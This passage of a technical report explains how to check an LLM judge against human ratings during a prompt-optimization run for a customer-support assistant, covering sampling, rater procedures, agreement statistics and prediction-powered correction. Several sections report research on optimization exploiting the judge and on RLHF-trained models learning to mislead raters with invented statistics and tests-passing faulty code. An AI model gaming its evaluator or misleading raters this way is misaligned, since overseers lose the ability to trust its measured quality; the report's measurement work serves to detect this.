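| Leading prompt, judges disagree | 40 |
| The other 19 prompts in the round | 40 |
| Fixed comparison set | 30 |

The leading prompt gets 130 of the 200 because it is the version the company would deploy. These ratings, weighted as above, estimate both its human pass rate and its score gap. The 40 replies from the other prompts show how much the judge overrates an ordinary candidate. With samples this small, a single check can detect only a large difference between the leader and the rest, and detecting smaller ones takes several checks.

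Thirty stored replies should be enough for the team to notice a major change in the raters. If the team has just edited the judge's instructions or hired new raters, it should move some ratings from the other prompts to the fixed set. If the team has no plan to repair the judge, it can skip the second judge and draw all 130 of the leader's replies at random.

### The rating procedure

Human raters and the judge should work from the same written criteria. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies from shopping chatbots, each rated by three people on five-point scales. With a short rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement with the human ratings of toxicity was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.40. With the longer guideline the human annotators had used, its alpha rose to 0.76. The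 guideline had mixed effects on bias and personalization, so shared instructions don't guarantee agreement. Without them, a team may mistake a difference in instructions for a failure of the judge. The criteria should also state the direction of the scale. Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 on toxicity with the short rubric, and reversing its scores raised this to 0.39.

Raters need to know what a correct answer looks like. For the support assistant, they could be experienced support staff who can look up the order and the company's policies. A short test on replies with known faults will show who is ready to rate.

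The rating sheet should show the customer's message, the reply and any records needed to check it. It should not show the judge's score, the prompt or round that produced the reply, or why the reply was selected. A rater who knows that two judges disagreed about a reply will look harder for faults in it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, likewise hid which version of a model had written each output. They also let each rater see a question only once, because seeing it again might make it easier to judge. So if two prompts produce replies to the same customer message, those replies should go to different raters.

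Each rater should get the stored and current replies mixed together in a separate random order. People may become stricter or more careless during a session, and if the current replies all came last, that shift would look like a change in the assistant.

Two raters should independently rate at least a quarter of the replies. The team should choose these replies at random before any ratings arrive, because choosing the ones that look odd would exaggerate disagreement. For this check, giving 50 of the 200 replies a second rating brings the total to 250 ratings.

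Both raters should record their original verdicts before discussing them. Discussion may produce a better final answer, but it erases the evidence of how difficult the reply was to rate. The rule for settling disagreements also affects the results. When their five experts tied, Granqvist and colleagues took the lowest of the tied scores. Suppose two support raters disagree on 12% of replies. Counting each of those replies as half a pass adds 6 points to the human pass rate across the sample. Counting them as fails removes those 6 points and widens the score gap by the same amount, even though the judge's verdicts are unchanged. Averaging the two ratings avoids this increase.

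### Estimating the human ceiling

The replies rated by two people also give the human ceiling, which is the agreement between those two people. It can be compared with the judge's agreement only if both figures use the same replies, statistic and weights. The judge's verdict should also be compared with one person's rating at a time, not a majority vote.

Suppose three raters each give the right verdict on 90% of replies and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies, which is the human ceiling, and the majority of all three is right on 97%. A judge that is right on 85%, also with independent mistakes, is less accurate than any of the raters, but it matches the majority on 83% of replies and so appears to exceed the ceiling. It matches a single rater on 78%, which correctly puts it below the ceiling.

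In this example, a perfect judge would match a single rater on 90% of replies. A judge can therefore exceed the human ceiling, which is a benchmark for ordinary human performance.

A team can also check whether raters give the same score when they see a question twice. Granqvist and colleagues repeated five of their 30 questions, and on average the experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases. Five questions are too few for a precise figure, but a judge is unlikely to match a person's scores much more consistently than that person repeats them.

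Agreement between the experts depended on the criterion. Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, clarity and whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope. Pooling the criteria gave 0.54, which hides the low agreement on those three. On scope, one expert marked 1 of 30 answers as below target and another marked 13, because they read the rubric differently. Such disagreement limits how closely a judge can match the experts. Retraining the judge would not remove that limit, so the rubric needs clearer wording.

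The ceiling should be re-estimated at each check. Suppose the judge's agreement with individual raters falls from 85% to 78%. If the raters' agreement with each other also falls, from 88% to 81%, the replies have probably become harder to rate. If it stays at 88%, the judge has probably become less accurate. With 50 doubly rated replies, the ceiling has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so a 7-point fall is meaningful only if it persists over several checks.

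### When the criteria shift

Raters often work out what they want by looking at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners building automatic checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. As they graded its outputs, five of them wanted to add criteria for new kinds of failure and also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had started by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

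The team called this criteria drift and doubted that more time would end it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behavior. The study was small, and its participants were developers who set their own criteria in sessions of up to 40 minutes. It shows that criteria can shift, but not how much they would shift among trained raters with a written guide.

Raters may get used to new behavior that appears during an optimization run. After reading several hundred replies that end by assuring the customer that the issue is resolved, they may stop objecting to that assurance. The human pass rate would then rise and the score gap would shrink, even if neither the replies nor the judge had improved. The team can check for this by having raters rate the fixed comparison set again. If they passed 21 of its 30 replies at the first check and now pass 24, they may have become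 more lenient by 10 percentage points. In that case, a rise from 70% to 80% on current replies would not be evidence of improvement. A difference of three replies could also be chance, so the team should have people rate more stored replies before drawing a conclusion.

If raters begin with practice replies, much of the drift can happen before the first check. One participant in the study thought everyone should review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. The support team could do the same, write down what it learns, and exclude those replies from the measurements. During a check, the criteria stay fixed and raters note any changes they would like. If the team adopts a change, raters grade the fixed set under the new criteria so that later results can be compared with it.

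Rating accuracy, completeness and tone separately makes it easier to see which standard has changed. Three of the participants had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind when giving one overall grade. Code is better for checking simple requirements such as a word limit.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Two careful raters can disagree because the criteria allow both answers. For example, one may pass a correct but curt support reply, while the other fails it for its tone. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with response sets, where a rater marks every reasonable option. They proved that it is impossible to determine from forced choices alone how many raters found both options reasonable.

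People and judges may decide borderline replies differently. Suppose 20 of 100 replies could reasonably pass or fail, and people and the judge agree on the other 80. Forced to choose, people fail 15 of the 20, while the judge passes them all. Their scores differ by 15 points, even though every one of the judge's verdicts is defensible. If the search then produces more borderline replies, the gap will grow for the same reason.

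The effect can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

The simplest remedy is to give both people and the judge an extra option, "either verdict is defensible". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as good for selecting a judge as three forced-choice ratings. Collecting three ratings instead of one also helped more than any other change they tested. The support team could therefore add the option everywhere and collect a third rating only when two people disagree about a reply.

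When a rater would accept either verdict, the judge's pass or fail should count as a match. The human pass rate then becomes a range. With 60 clear passes, 20 clear fails and 20 replies rated "either", it runs from 60% to 80%. The results should include the share of "either" ratings as a separate figure, because a search could raise the judge's score by producing more borderline replies. Raters should briefly explain each "either" rating, or they may use it to avoid difficult decisions.

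### When raters believe wrong answers

If a wrong reply convinces both the judge and the rater, the score gap stays near zero and the check misses the error. Wen and colleagues studied whether optimization makes this more likely. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The rewards came from reward models for the answers and from two simple tests for the programs. People then had up to three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and up to ten minutes for a program.

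| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. Raters described arguments that contained invented statistics, and some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort does not explain their errors.

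The increases are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and prone to reward hacking (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Their objection concerns training, so the figures from before training probably still hold. Even before training, raters under time pressure accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs.

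The most direct remedies are to give raters more time and access to the facts. Support raters should open the order record before passing a reply that says a refund is on its way. At each check, perhaps 20 replies should also go to an expert who verifies every claim with no time limit. Similarly, the correct answers in the question-answering experiment's benchmark came from combining the judgments of three to five people who had no time limits.

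The team can also measure how often raters miss factual errors by taking good replies from the current leading prompt, changing one fact in each, such as the deadline for a return, and mixing them in with the ordinary replies. If raters pass 2 of 20 altered replies at the first check and 8 of 20 at a later one, a high human pass rate on ordinary replies has become less trustworthy. The team must leave the altered replies out of the agreement and score-gap calculations.

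### When raters use a language model

Some raters may ask a language model for the answer. If that model shares the judge's errors, the measured agreement will be too high. Suppose the judge agrees with attentive people on 80% of replies, and a quarter of the ratings come from a model that agrees with the judge on 96%. The measured agreement is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 96% = 84%.

Software for detecting machine-written text is no use when a rating is just a pass or a fail. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing raters with each other after accounting for a model's labels. Among the replies that the model passed, attentive raters will fail some, and will tend to fail the same ones. Someone who copies the model passes them all, so their ratings contain no information about which replies the others failed.

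The method has theoretical guarantees under its assumptions about how workers cheat, but it needs labels from a language model like the one the workers use. It also needs many replies with more than one rating, so it suits a large outside workforce better than a check with 50 second ratings. For a check that small, the support team would do better to use its own staff, tell them not to consult a language model, and ask them to note which line of the order record or policy supports each verdict on accuracy. The team can also include a few replies that the judge is known to have misjudged. A rater who repeats the judge's mistake on most of them may be copying a model or may have been misled by the same wording. A short conversation with the rater about those replies should help the team tell which.

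## Measuring agreement and the score gap

After a calibration check, the support team has a list of replies with two verdicts each, one from the judge and one from a person. The team can summarize these verdicts with several measures, and the same judge can look good on one and poor on another. The right measure depends on what the team wants to decide.

### Five statistics

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that get the same verdict from the judge and the person. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for agreement that would occur by chance:

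κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the person passed replies at their usual rates but independently of each other. If the person passes 50% of replies and the judge passes 55%, p_e is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For numerical scores, Pearson's correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against people's. Spearman's correlation does the same for ranks. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two scores. The score gap also takes direction into account, so overrating and underrating can cancel out.

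Suppose people give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5.

| | Scores | Correlation with people | Mean absolute error | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |
| Judge A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1 | +1 |
| Judge B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

Neither judge gives the same scores as people, and their errors are equally large. Judge A would still guide a search perfectly because it ranks the replies in the same order as people do, but its average score is no use as a measure of quality. Judge B gets the average right but would wrongly choose the third reply over the fourth.

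| Statistic | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Whether to act on single verdicts, for example by blocking replies that the judge fails |
| Cohen's kappa | Whether the judge distinguishes good replies from bad ones or just passes almost everything |
| Correlation | Whether to use the scores for ranking |
| Mean absolute error | How far to trust the score of one reply |
| Score gap | Whether to report the judge's average as quality, and whether the run is exploiting the judge |

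Published results often report agreement or the score gap, but not both. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts of 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69, and warned against treating correlation as agreement. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a judge whose ratings on one dimension had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the average of 16 experts, but whose mean rating was 3.50 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.59.

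Reporting both the absolute error and the signed score gap also helps, because together they show how much of a judge's error is overrating. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points against human ratings and a score gap of +23.0, so nearly all of its error was overrating. Qwen 2.5 7B had an error of 18.6 and a gap of +9.5, so a larger share of its error was underrating. The two judges correlated better with each other (0.53) than either did with people (0.28 and 0.34), which is a reason not to use a second judge in place of human ratings.

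When verdicts are pass or fail, both the mean absolute error and the score gap can be calculated from the number of replies that only the judge passes and the number that only people pass. If, out of 100 replies, the judge passes 10 that people fail and people pass 2 that the judge fails, the mean absolute error is 12 percentage points (the share of replies on which they disagree) and the score gap is 8 points (the difference between their pass rates).

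### Kappa when almost everything passes

Kappa can change dramatically while percent agreement stays the same. Both rows below describe 100 replies.

| | Both pass | Only judge passes | Only people pass | Both fail | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the replies pass | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Almost all pass | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

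In the second row, the judge and people each pass 95% of replies, so they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% by chance. They actually agree on 90%, slightly less than chance, because they never fail the same reply. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text extraction, two sets of ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11 because one score accounted for most of the ratings.

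The kappa of −0.05 reflects real disagreement, not just a quirk of the formula, since the judge caught none of the five replies that people failed. But five replies are very few, and kappa would have been 0.16 if the judge and people had failed one reply in common, and 0.37 if they had failed two in common.

Some researchers use statistics that are less sensitive to lopsided verdicts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus 1, so it is 0.80 in both rows. AC1 is 0.80 in the first row and 0.89 in the second, even though the judge in the second row missed every failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) more cautiously reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected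 figures.

Splitting agreement into two rates is more informative than reporting a single agreement rate. Sensitivity is how often the judge passes a reply that people passed, and specificity is how often it fails a reply that people failed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting both, along with Youden's J, which is their sum minus 1. A judge that passes replies at random has a J of zero.

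Here is one judge at two stages of a successful run, with the same sensitivity and specificity at both.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agreement | 85% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Score gap | +5 points | −7 points |

Kappa falls and agreement rises, although the judge treats good and bad replies exactly as before. The score gap changes too. With θ as the human pass rate,

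score gap = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity)

If the judge's error rates stay constant, the gap shrinks as quality improves, because there are fewer bad replies to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail by mistake. So if the human pass rate has risen and the gap has grown, the judge's error rates must have changed. A growing gap alongside a falling human pass rate is harder to interpret, because an unchanged judge could produce it.

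The treatment of ties can widen the difference between agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbot answers. It reports agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the difference to chance agreement. Chance can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if the two answers win equally often and there are no ties. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa probably includes them, which would account for much of the rest. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the best judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the same calculation gives.

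The same study gives the team good reason to measure agreement on its own task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness.

### Correlation when scores bunch together

Correlation depends on how much the outputs differ in quality as well as on the judge's accuracy. If the judge's score is the human score plus an independent error, then

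r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and e is that of the judge's error. With σ = 1 and e = 1.02, the correlation is 0.70. If the human scores become half as spread out and the error stays the same, it is 0.5 / √(0.25 + 1.04) = 0.44. The mean absolute error doesn't change.

A successful run tends to leave little variation in scores to rank, because weak replies disappear and most of the rest score 4 or 5. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* describes the same problem on a dimension where the judge and the experts both scored near the top of the scale.

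So a fall in correlation from 0.70 to 0.44 is not evidence that the judge has deteriorated, and retraining it may be the wrong response. The fall still matters to the search, because the remaining candidates now differ less from each other while the judge's errors are the same size, so it will choose the wrong candidate more often. Checking the mean absolute error and the spread of human scores alongside the correlation shows whether the judge's errors have grown or the candidates' scores have moved closer together.

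A wider range of answer quality can also inflate the correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to a set of comparable ones, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the comparable answers apart. A support team that pooled the original prompt's replies with those from round 30 could get a similarly inflated correlation.

### Ranking replies to the same message

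The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings across all replies can be high even if the judge picks the wrong reply to every message. Suppose a model answers an easy message and a difficult one under each of two prompts.

| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy message, prompt A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy message, prompt B | 8 | 9 |
| Difficult message, prompt A | 4 | 3 |
| Difficult message, prompt B | 3 | 4 |

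The correlation over the four replies is 0.92 because the judge and people both rate replies to the easy message higher. But on both messages, people rate prompt A's reply higher and the judge rates prompt B's higher. A search can only choose between prompts, not which messages customers send, so the judge must correctly rank replies to the same message.

Agreement between the judge and people on replies to the same message can be measured by subtracting each message's average score from the scores of its replies, separately for the judge and for people, and correlating the differences. In the example, the correlation is −1.

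Landesberg's study, published in March 2026, used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four comparable answers to each. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the overall correlation could be 0.47 even though the correlation within prompts was only 0.27.

To show what this costs, Landesberg calculated recovery, the share of the possible gain that selection by the judge achieves:

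recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks)

Each term is an average reference score. If four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74. Picking the best answer gives a recovery of 100%, while picking the second best gives −27%, because 0.70 is below the random average. Over the whole dataset, the judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

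In the normal model from the beginning of this report, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so it would be 27% here. Ties probably explain part of why actual recovery was lower. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and in two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score. When the scores differed, the judge agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time, but counting each tie as a coin toss lowers this to 55.2%.

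The rule of thumb also held for five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%. The rule failed badly in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers from a single model, where the correlation was 0.29 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small to be strong evidence, but it resembles ordinary best-of-n sampling more closely than the main study does.

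Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can reduce ties. In a separate test of picking the better answer from each of 7,000 matched pairs, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery figures, but both methods judged the same pairs.

The advantage of comparing answers disappeared in a stricter best-of-four test, where the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26.2% by scoring answers separately and 12.3% by comparing them. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% by scoring separately and 68.6% by comparing. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. These results come from only 100 and 40 prompts, so it is best to test both methods on the candidates the search produces.

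These recovery figures may not reflect human opinion. The reference scores in the main study came with the dataset, and Landesberg does not say that people supplied them. The answers appear to be the ones used in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 provided the reference scores. The distinction between overall and within-prompt correlation applies whoever supplies the reference scores, but the size of the gap could be quite different with human ratings.

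Random errors also affect the support run less than best-of-four selection. The run chooses a prompt by its pass rate on 100 messages, which averages out many mistakes on single replies but not a bias toward one prompt's replies. To check for such a bias, the team can have the leading prompt and its closest rival answer the same new messages, then have both the judge and people pick the better reply. If the judge picks the leader's reply on 70% of the messages and people pick it on 50%, the leader probably ranks first because of the judge's bias.

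Rescaling the judge's scores can't repair the ranking, because any adjustment that keeps higher scores higher leaves the order unchanged. When Landesberg tried such adjustments on the five judges, overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery did not improve. Adjusting the judge's average is still useful for estimating how good a candidate is.

### Correcting the judge's average

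The judge can score thousands of replies, but its average may be biased. Human ratings don't have that bias, but there are few of them, so their average is imprecise. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts from the judge's average on the large set and subtracts the score gap measured on the replies that people rated:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on rated replies − human rate on rated replies)

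Suppose the leading prompt answers 2,100 new messages. People rate 100 of the replies, chosen at random, and the judge scores them all. It passes 80% of the 2,000 replies that people did not rate. Of the 100 rated replies, it passes 82 and people pass 74. The judge alone passes 10, and people alone pass 2. The corrected rate is

80% − (82% − 74%) = 72%

This figure is lower than the 74% of rated replies that people passed, because the rated replies seem, by chance, to be slightly better than the others. The judge passed 82% of the rated replies but only 80% of the rest.

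Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the standard error for pass-or-fail labels. With n replies scored only by the judge, m rated replies, p as the judge's pass rate and D as the share of disagreements, it is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (D − gap²)/m]

In the example, the standard error is √[0.16/2,000 + (0.12 − 0.0064)/100] = 0.035. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on either side of the estimate, so the human pass rate is probably between 65% and 79%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 rated replies, so having the judge score 20,000 more would barely narrow the interval.

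| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 replies | 80% | ±1.8 points |
| People alone, 100 replies | 74% | ±8.6 points |
| Both, corrected | 72% | ±6.8 points |

The judge's estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't include the corrected rate. In 50 runs by Landesberg and Narayan, intervals calculated from raw judge scores never contained the reference value. The corrected interval is about as wide as one calculated from 158 human ratings alone.

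Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similar benefit with real data when estimating the share of a shopping search engine's top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, roughly the error expected from 48 human-labelled queries alone. Using the model's judgments on only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same result.

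A poor judge can make this simple correction worse than no correction. If the judge alone had passed 16 of the 100 rated replies and people alone had passed 8, the score gap would still be 8 points and the corrected rate still 72%, but the margin would be 9.6 points. The team would do better to ignore the judge. A refinement known as PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate on rated replies + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on rated replies)

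With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human ratings. In the original example, the best λ is about 0.73, which gives 72.5% with a margin of 6.5 points. The judge's usefulness depends on its squared correlation with the human ratings, which is roughly the share of the human sample's variance that a large number of judge scores can remove. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises using the method only when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation in the example is 0.45. His software also does not report a corrected result from fewer than 15 human labels.

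The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, testing for differences on raw judge scores produced too many false positives, and for many agreement statistics the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error produces narrow intervals, so even a small bias in favour of one system looks like a real difference.

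The rated replies must be a random sample of the replies whose average the team wants to know. If the team samples unevenly, for example by taking extra replies on which two judges disagree, it needs to apply the weights described earlier to both averages in the gap. If it uses earlier ratings to choose which replies to rate next, it needs other methods. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that earlier preferences don't influence which items people rate.

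### Why each candidate needs its own ratings

The score gap can change from one candidate to the next, so subtracting a gap measured once may not correct later candidates' scores. In the invented example with the confident ending, the judge overrated the original prompt by 3 points and prompt B by 11. Subtracting 3 from prompt B's score would still leave it 8 points too high.

Another method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, seems better suited to reuse because it relies on the judge's error rates:

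corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Correcting the judge's pass rate for its sensitivity and specificity works even when a new candidate produces far more good replies, provided those two rates stay the same. But selection tends to change them, because it favours candidates whose bad replies the judge passes. The correction then magnifies the resulting error because it divides by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is less than 1 for an imperfect judge.

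Fiedler uses exam questions with known answers to show how wrong the result can be. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates shared between models | −33.0 points |
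| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points |

No correction was reliable with a judge this poor. Sharing the error rates made an already wrong estimate much worse, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Using separate labels gave the right sign but still overstated Gemma's lead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points.

The team can concentrate fresh human ratings on the leading prompt, since collecting them for all 20 prompts in every round would defeat the purpose of having a judge. The team can then use these ratings to test whether a correction made at the start of the run still works for that prompt.

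### Testing whether an earlier correction still holds

Landesberg and Narayan propose such a test. They first fit a function that predicts the reference score from the judge's score and, optionally, features such as the answer's length. For each new policy, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt, they collect reference scores for a small sample of answers and calculate the residuals:

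residual = reference score − predicted score

If the average residual is zero, the earlier correction gives the right average for the new policy. If it is clearly below zero, the judge overrates the new policy by more than the correction allows for. The team then has to fit a new correction or stop reporting quality levels based on the old one.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and the starting policy was Llama 3.3 70B. Three new policies passed: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. A fourth was deliberately confusing and unhelpful. Its average residual was −0.31, meaning the correction overstated its quality by almost a third of the 0-to-1 scale, but the policy still ranked last.

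The reference scores came from GPT-5, not people, so any mistakes the two models share would leave the residuals at zero. The unhelpful policy was also an easy case, because nobody had optimized it to raise the judge's scores.

A search is more likely to produce something like prompt B. When the judge passed a reply from the original prompt, people agreed 88% of the time (64 of 73), and when the judge failed one, people passed it 22% of the time (6 of 27). For prompt B, the judge passes 81 replies and fails 19, so the predicted human pass rate is

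0.81 × 88% + 0.19 × 22% ≈ 75%

People actually pass 70% of replies, so the average residual is about −5 points. With 100 rated replies, its standard error is about 4 points, so the test would usually miss a residual this small. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each policy, which is enough to detect a residual of −31 points but often not one of −5. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the correction still works.

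Errors in different kinds of reply can also cancel out. If the judge has begun to overrate refund replies and underrate delivery replies by the same amount, and there are equal numbers of each, the average residual stays at zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest calculating the average residual separately for each tenth of the score range. With a pass-or-fail judge, the team could calculate it for each type of message instead.

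A judge's scores are especially suspect when it grades its own model's output. When GPT-4o mini graded its own programs in a coding test, the average residual was −0.065. If the support assistant and the judge use the same model, the team should test a correction before carrying it over.

### What to plot at every check

A handful of numbers is enough to follow a run. The figures below are invented and describe the leading prompt at three checks.

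| | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| Human pass rate, corrected | 74% | 78% | 76% |
| Score gap | 4 points | 7 points | 16 points |
| Specificity | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Judge and people choose the same reply, leader against closest rival | 68% | 64% | 55% |
| People prefer the leader to the original prompt | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Each human figure needs an error bar. Samples of this size could easily produce the fall from 78% to 76% by chance, but without an error bar it looks like a decline in quality. Specificity needs particular care late in a run because it depends only on the replies that people fail. Plotting the number of those replies next to it helps to prevent overreaction. When the judge rates the leader and its rival as tied, the tie counts as half a match, as in Landesberg's calculation.

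The last row gives the most direct evidence of whether the run has improved anything. A person compares replies from the original prompt and the current leader to the same new messages, side by side in random order, without knowing which prompt produced which reply. If people prefer the leader's reply on 55 of 100 messages, prefer the original's on 30 and call 15 a tie, the leader's preference rate is 55% plus half of 15%, or 62.5%. The 95% margin is about 9 points, so the leader is very likely better than the original.

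Side-by-side comparison has two advantages over pass rates. Raters who have become stricter or more lenient since the first check usually apply the same standard to both replies, so the change largely cancels out. People can also prefer one of two replies that would both pass, so the comparison can detect changes in quality that pass rates miss. The judge should make the same comparisons. If it picks the leader more and more often while people's preference for the leader levels off or falls back towards 50%, the later rounds have mostly raised the judge's score.

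## How many ratings one check needs

The number of ratings a check needs depends on the smallest drop in agreement that would change what the team does, and on how often the team can accept missing a drop that large. If agreement starts at 85%, and the support team would continue the run at 80% but stop it at 75%, it needs enough ratings to detect a fall to 75%. Collecting the extra ratings needed to detect a fall to 80% would be a waste, because the team wouldn't act on it.

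### The margin of error

If people rate n random replies and match the judge's verdict on a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 85% agreement, the margin is 70 points divided by √n. The margin for the score gap is 1.96 × √((D − gap²)/n), where D is the share of items on which the judge and the human disagree. The table uses a D of 15% and a gap of 3 points.

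| Ratings | Margin for agreement | Margin for the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.8 points | 13.8 points |
| 100 | 7.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 3.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ratings. The total number of replies makes almost no difference, so 200 ratings are about as informative about 5 million replies as about 50,000.

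### Small samples need a different interval

The standard margin-of-error formula fails for small samples and for agreement rates near 0% or 100%. If the judge and people agree on all of the first 15 replies, the formula gives a margin of zero. But a judge whose true agreement rate is 85% would match people on all 15 about 9% of the time (0.85¹⁵).

Arawjo measured how often this happens while developing evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluation results. He drew many small samples from pass-or-fail data whose true pass rate he knew, and counted how often each type of 95% interval contained that rate. Some of the data was synthetic, with pass rates as extreme as 2% and 98%, and some came from real benchmark results.

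| Items | Standard interval, synthetic data | Standard interval, real data | Wilson interval, synthetic data | Wilson interval, real data |
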